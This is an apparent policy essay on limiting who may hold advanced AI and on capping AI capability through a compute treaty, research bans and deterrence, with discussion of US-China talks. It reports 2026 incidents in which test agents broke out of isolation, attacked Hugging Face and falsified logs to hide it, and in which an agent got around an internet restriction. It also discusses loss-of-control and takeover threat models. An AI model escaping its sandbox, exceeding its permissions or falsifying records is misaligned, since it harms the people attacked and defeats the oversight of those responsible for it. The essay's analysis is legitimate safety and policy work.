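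This calculation leaves out people outside the circle who need protection. In June about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, a small fraction of those that Anthropic thought would need such tools. A hospital outside the programme benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but nobody fixes the unusual software that only the hospital uses. This exclusion does more harm the longer attackers have comparable models. A small circle is therefore easiest to justify in the first months, when few attackers have anything similar.

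The other objection is that the holders may use their advantage against everyone else. The most detailed published work on this is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They observe that people who seize power have always needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials, allowing someone to seize power without needing their consent.

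Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal only to them. Somebody could hide a loyalty in systems that others, including the army, then adopt. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. Restricted release bears most directly on the last danger.

None of the models released in 2026 is known to be capable of anything like this, and competing companies, charities and public agencies are unlikely to conspire together. The danger is greater earlier, when only the laboratory's staff, or its staff and one government, have access to a new model. The 30-day review prolongs that period, although it may also catch a model too dangerous to release.

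Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems, so that no single group has them alone. Preventing a monopoly might take only a dozen holders who do not answer to one another, such as rival laboratories, courts, legislatures and the safety institutes of several countries. Adding them would hardly change the risk of misuse, provided that each could protect the model from theft, because millions of unvetted people would still have no access to an unrestricted model.

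## Proposed ceilings on AI capability

A dozen independent holders of advanced AI could keep one another in check, but they might not be able to stop a model that acts against the wishes of them all. Some researchers therefore propose a ceiling on how capable an AI system anyone may build.

### When a trustworthy holder is not enough

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues for a treaty on the grounds that developers could lose control of a superintelligent system. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years. AI companies are openly trying to build systems that surpass people at every mental task, and may soon succeed. Developers don't write goals into these systems. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers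 until the system behaves well enough, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. A system with the wrong goals and far greater abilities than ours could defeat any attempt to stop it, so its makers would get no second try. If all of this is true, a careful democracy that builds superintelligence endangers everyone almost as much as a reckless dictator would.

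In the simple model, p is then already high for the first holder. Suppose that building a superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, roughly what many experts believe, according to Scher and colleagues. If five developers each build one and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41%, and keeping four of them out would cut it to 10%. But developers use similar methods, so their failures are probably linked. If those methods either give every system the goals its makers intended or fail for all of them, the chance is 10% whether one developer goes ahead or five. Limiting access would then do almost nothing to reduce the risk, but a ceiling would still reduce it by stopping every developer from building a superintelligence.

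The most disputed premise is the one about goals. Scher and colleagues point out that users can trick today's models into breaking their rules, and that the models sometimes cheat at tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that training is imprecise, but not that more capable systems would turn against people. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most put the chance below 10%.

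One reply is that alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, may succeed in time. Several companies hope that AI will do much of this research itself. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work, but object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on. Their objection is a good reason not to rely on this plan alone, but it does not show that the plan will fail, since people may be able to check a solution they could not have found.

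The other reply is that a careful leader is safer than a pause that others ignore. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. If only the careful developers stopped, a less careful one would build the first superintelligence. This is a strong objection to a voluntary pause by one company or country, but a much weaker one to a ceiling that everyone has to obey. It also assumes the leader can solve the alignment problem within its lead, which may be only a few months.

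### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

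On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during tests, dating back to April, that its staff had misconfigured. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

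OpenAI and Anthropic would be on almost any list of approved holders. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, but vetting could not have prevented these breaches because they happened in its own tests. The incidents are good evidence that an access limit can fail even when the holder means well and knows the technology better than anyone. They also show that a developer may take days or longer to notice a breach.

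The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. They used unapproved means to pursue their assigned task, and there is no sign that they sought power over people. The harm was limited, and people stopped the agents. It is also unclear how many similar tests passed without trouble. The falsified logs are the most worrying detail, because plans to supervise stronger systems depend on accurate records of what those systems do. But the incidents can't show whether developers will correct this behaviour as models improve or it will become harder to detect.

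Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public, but it was not a ceiling on capability either. OpenAI still had the model, and by 1 December AISI had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A treaty to cap training compute

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would limit what developers may build by capping training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. They would prefer to cap a model's abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

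The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

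Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds: the one by Scher and colleagues, one led by Al Ramiah, one led by Miotti, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 | none given |
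| Miotti | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

Aguirre would also bar anyone from running a model at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking nearly all AI chips to enforce their cap. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Members would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. They would also monitor chip factories so that new chips could not go missing on the way to customers.

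Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow cables would let people use existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

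Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They think that 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 hidden chips could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Reaching a cap of 10^27 would take 100,000 chips nearly four months, and somebody would probably notice. The higher cap is therefore easier to police, but it leaves a smaller margin if dangerous abilities appear sooner than expected. The lower cap has a margin because models trained at that level in 2025 did not have such abilities, and 1,000 hidden chips would take 32 years to reach 10^27.

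An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The treaty is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its cap binds the leading powers as much as anyone else. But the council must agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The complaints procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each government's intelligence service to make up for this, and would give whistleblowers protection and asylum.

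Members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent computing power in member countries under supervision, though members might stop that too. Members would then impose sanctions and, if a country kept working towards superintelligence, take unspecified measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. They would promise not to obstruct one another's reasonable efforts to do so. Scher and colleagues defend this severity by pointing out that the NPT survived four new nuclear states, whereas even one superintelligence might be too many. This is a fair point if they are right about the danger, but such severe enforcement also means that a mistaken accusation could start a war.

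### Restrictions on research

Finke notes that better algorithms and training data would keep raising what developers can achieve below a compute cap. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do in three days what would have taken them two years at the start. Sudden advances make the problem worse. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much compute as about two years of typical progress.

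The coalition could keep lowering the cap, but it would eventually have to supervise home computers, which was Toner's objection to limits on a fixed capability. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes general AI more capable and research that would make cheating easier, such as ways to train one model on many scattered chips. They say banning research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative here.

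Compliance would be hard to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic advances in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are useful. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

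Scher guesses that making this research a crime would reduce effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years under the ban would bring at most about as much improvement as one year without it. A ban could therefore be useful even if some people broke it. But the guess is speculative, as Scher says, and a secret government project might employ the people who matter most to the research.

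Scher lists 28 methods that could help with verification. For example, auditors could work inside AI companies, and software could screen the companies' code for forbidden experiments. Inspectors at large data centres could check whether a training run uses unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder for a secret laboratory to apply its discoveries on a large scale. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising ways to detect secret projects. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only 16 years after the Soviet Union created Biopreparat.

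Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make it harder. Today a secret project needs expert staff, any of whom might reveal it. If AI systems learn to do the research, the project may need only chips and a copy of a capable enough model. This is a good argument for acting early, but it also means that a treaty designed for the models of 2025 could be out of date by the time governments sign it.

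Scher warns that governments could use some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A government that interviews scientists, monitors their computers and gives them lie detector tests could easily do the same to its critics. Biologists could agree among themselves not to make mirror bacteria, partly because no industry depended on them, but many AI researchers would lose their jobs under this ban.

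### When to lift a cap

Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to last, perhaps for decades, until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. One of the conditions they suggest for lifting it is that researchers have reliably solved alignment problems for several years. Finke asks how governments could agree that such a condition has been met.

A fixed end date for the cap is easy to verify, but it may arrive before the danger has passed, and companies could spend the last years preparing to race. An expert council could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it. Finke also considers waiting for a period without serious AI incidents. Such a period would be weak evidence about systems stronger than the permitted ones, and somebody who wanted the cap to continue could deliberately cause an incident.

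Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

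Governments would be more likely to sign Finke's version than one that might last for decades. But any member that wanted the cap to end could refuse to extend it. Withdrawal is also a serious risk, because a country leaving the treaty would keep its chips, as Japan kept its fleet. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories instead, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

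### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states may hold one another back without a treaty. In their view, if one state seems close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals will fear both that the project might succeed and that its makers might lose control of it. The rivals could respond by spying on the project, secretly damaging its training runs or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. Every great power can expect this response, which should deter it from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states say in advance how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

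In effect, this would set a ceiling at whatever level the rivals will tolerate. Without an agreed number, each could have a different level in mind. A missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas progress towards superintelligence may consist of many small improvements inside a company. A government may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or start a needless war if it acts on weak evidence.

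Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Algorithms and model weights are easy to copy, and the copies are even easier to hide than Iran's enriched uranium. A state that expects an attack can spread its chips over many sites.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has another weakness. Waltz's argument relies on punishment after an attack, so a state can safely wait. Under this scheme, a state that waits while a rival builds superintelligence may lose everything, which rewards striking first. Striking first against another nuclear power could be as dangerous as the project the strike is meant to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that governments will consider sabotage anyway and should do so openly. That seems right, and shared rules about data centres could prevent some accidents. But American companies already say they are trying to build superintelligence, and no rival government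 is publicly known to have sabotaged them for it. Either other governments don't yet believe the companies, or the threat of sabotage is weaker than the theory assumes.

### How each limit depends on the other

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues sets a ceiling that depends on access limits. It can work only while few actors can exceed the cap, so it keeps chips and chip-making equipment away from anyone who hasn't accepted the cap. Two powers could agree on nuclear ceilings because no third country came close to matching their arsenals. If many countries could make advanced AI chips, the coalition would have to persuade or coerce all of them.

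Access limits are easier to maintain when the ceiling is lower, because there is less to steal or publish. Scher doubts that any AI company could protect its models from a well-resourced state. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap by mid-2025, and many of the weights were public. Governments could not recall those copies by treaty. But if they had adopted the cap that year, nobody would have trained Mythos or had to decide who may use it.

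The ceiling would do less to reduce the dangers from models below it. A model that can help a novice make a known virus would still spread if developers could train it with the permitted compute, so DNA orders would still have to be screened and the publication of weights limited. With such a model, the ceiling would help mainly by giving defenders time to prepare before a stronger one appeared.

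### The case against a cap

President Trump objects that a slowdown would give up the American lead. After meeting President Xi in September 2026, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead of China, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Finke cites an estimate that puts the lead at around seven months. A cap that bound both countries would stop the lead from growing and might let China catch up to the limit. Scher and colleagues admit this drawback. But a longer lead also makes it safer to slow down, and a lead is worth little if the country that holds it can't control the AI it builds.

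Cheating on a capability ceiling would matter more than a small excess of warheads would have under New START. A state that secretly built a controllable superintelligence while its rivals kept to the cap could gain a decisive advantage. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that governments may cheat on a large scale. A government would have less reason to cheat if it expected to lose control of the system, so the treaty would be most stable among governments that accept the argument for it, though a new leader might reject that argument.

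The third objection is that a ceiling would deny people the benefits of more capable AI, which might, for example, speed up medical research and help programmers find security flaws before attackers do. A rough calculation shows that the case for delay depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death, about 62 million a year, and that a delay would remove a 10% risk of killing everyone alive. A delay of less than about 13 years would then save more lives than would be lost during it. If the risk were 1%, the delay would have to be shorter than 16 months.

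The calculation ignores future generations, and counting their loss would justify a much longer delay. It also overstates the benefits of superintelligence, since no technology will prevent every death, and it assumes that the delay works. The benefits are therefore a reason to reject a cap lasting decades if one thinks the risk is very small, but a poor reason to reject a short one. Scher and colleagues would exempt specific uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which would somewhat reduce the benefits lost under a cap.

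### Calls to slow down and talks with China

The incidents led some company leaders to ask for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Admitting evaluators doesn't limit what the companies build, though the evaluators could one day help to verify a ceiling.

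Later that month OpenAI went further. After an agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training, the company paused all other training of its most capable models that involved tool use. It said it would resume once it had confidence in additional safeguards. Such a pause is a ceiling while it lasts, but it binds only one company, and that company decides when to end it.

Governments have agreed to much less. Before the September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said AI should always remain under human control. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents.

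If an attack like the one on Hugging Face hit the other country, such a channel could be used to tell the victim that it was an accident. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

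Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Published accounts of the meeting don't mention an agreement on testing. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

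That understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that as of 28 November neither side had explained how it would work. The understanding restricts how armies use AI but does not cap how capable AI may become. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought after the September summit that its modest results might already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

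Domestic politics could change this, though probably not soon. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, said in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But she was speaking for herself, and Trump, who could veto a bill, still opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

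The United States is still tightening its limits on access. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China has little reason to accept a ceiling and foreign inspectors if the chip controls would continue. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would normally let members buy AI chips from one another under supervision, so China would regain access by accepting the ceiling.
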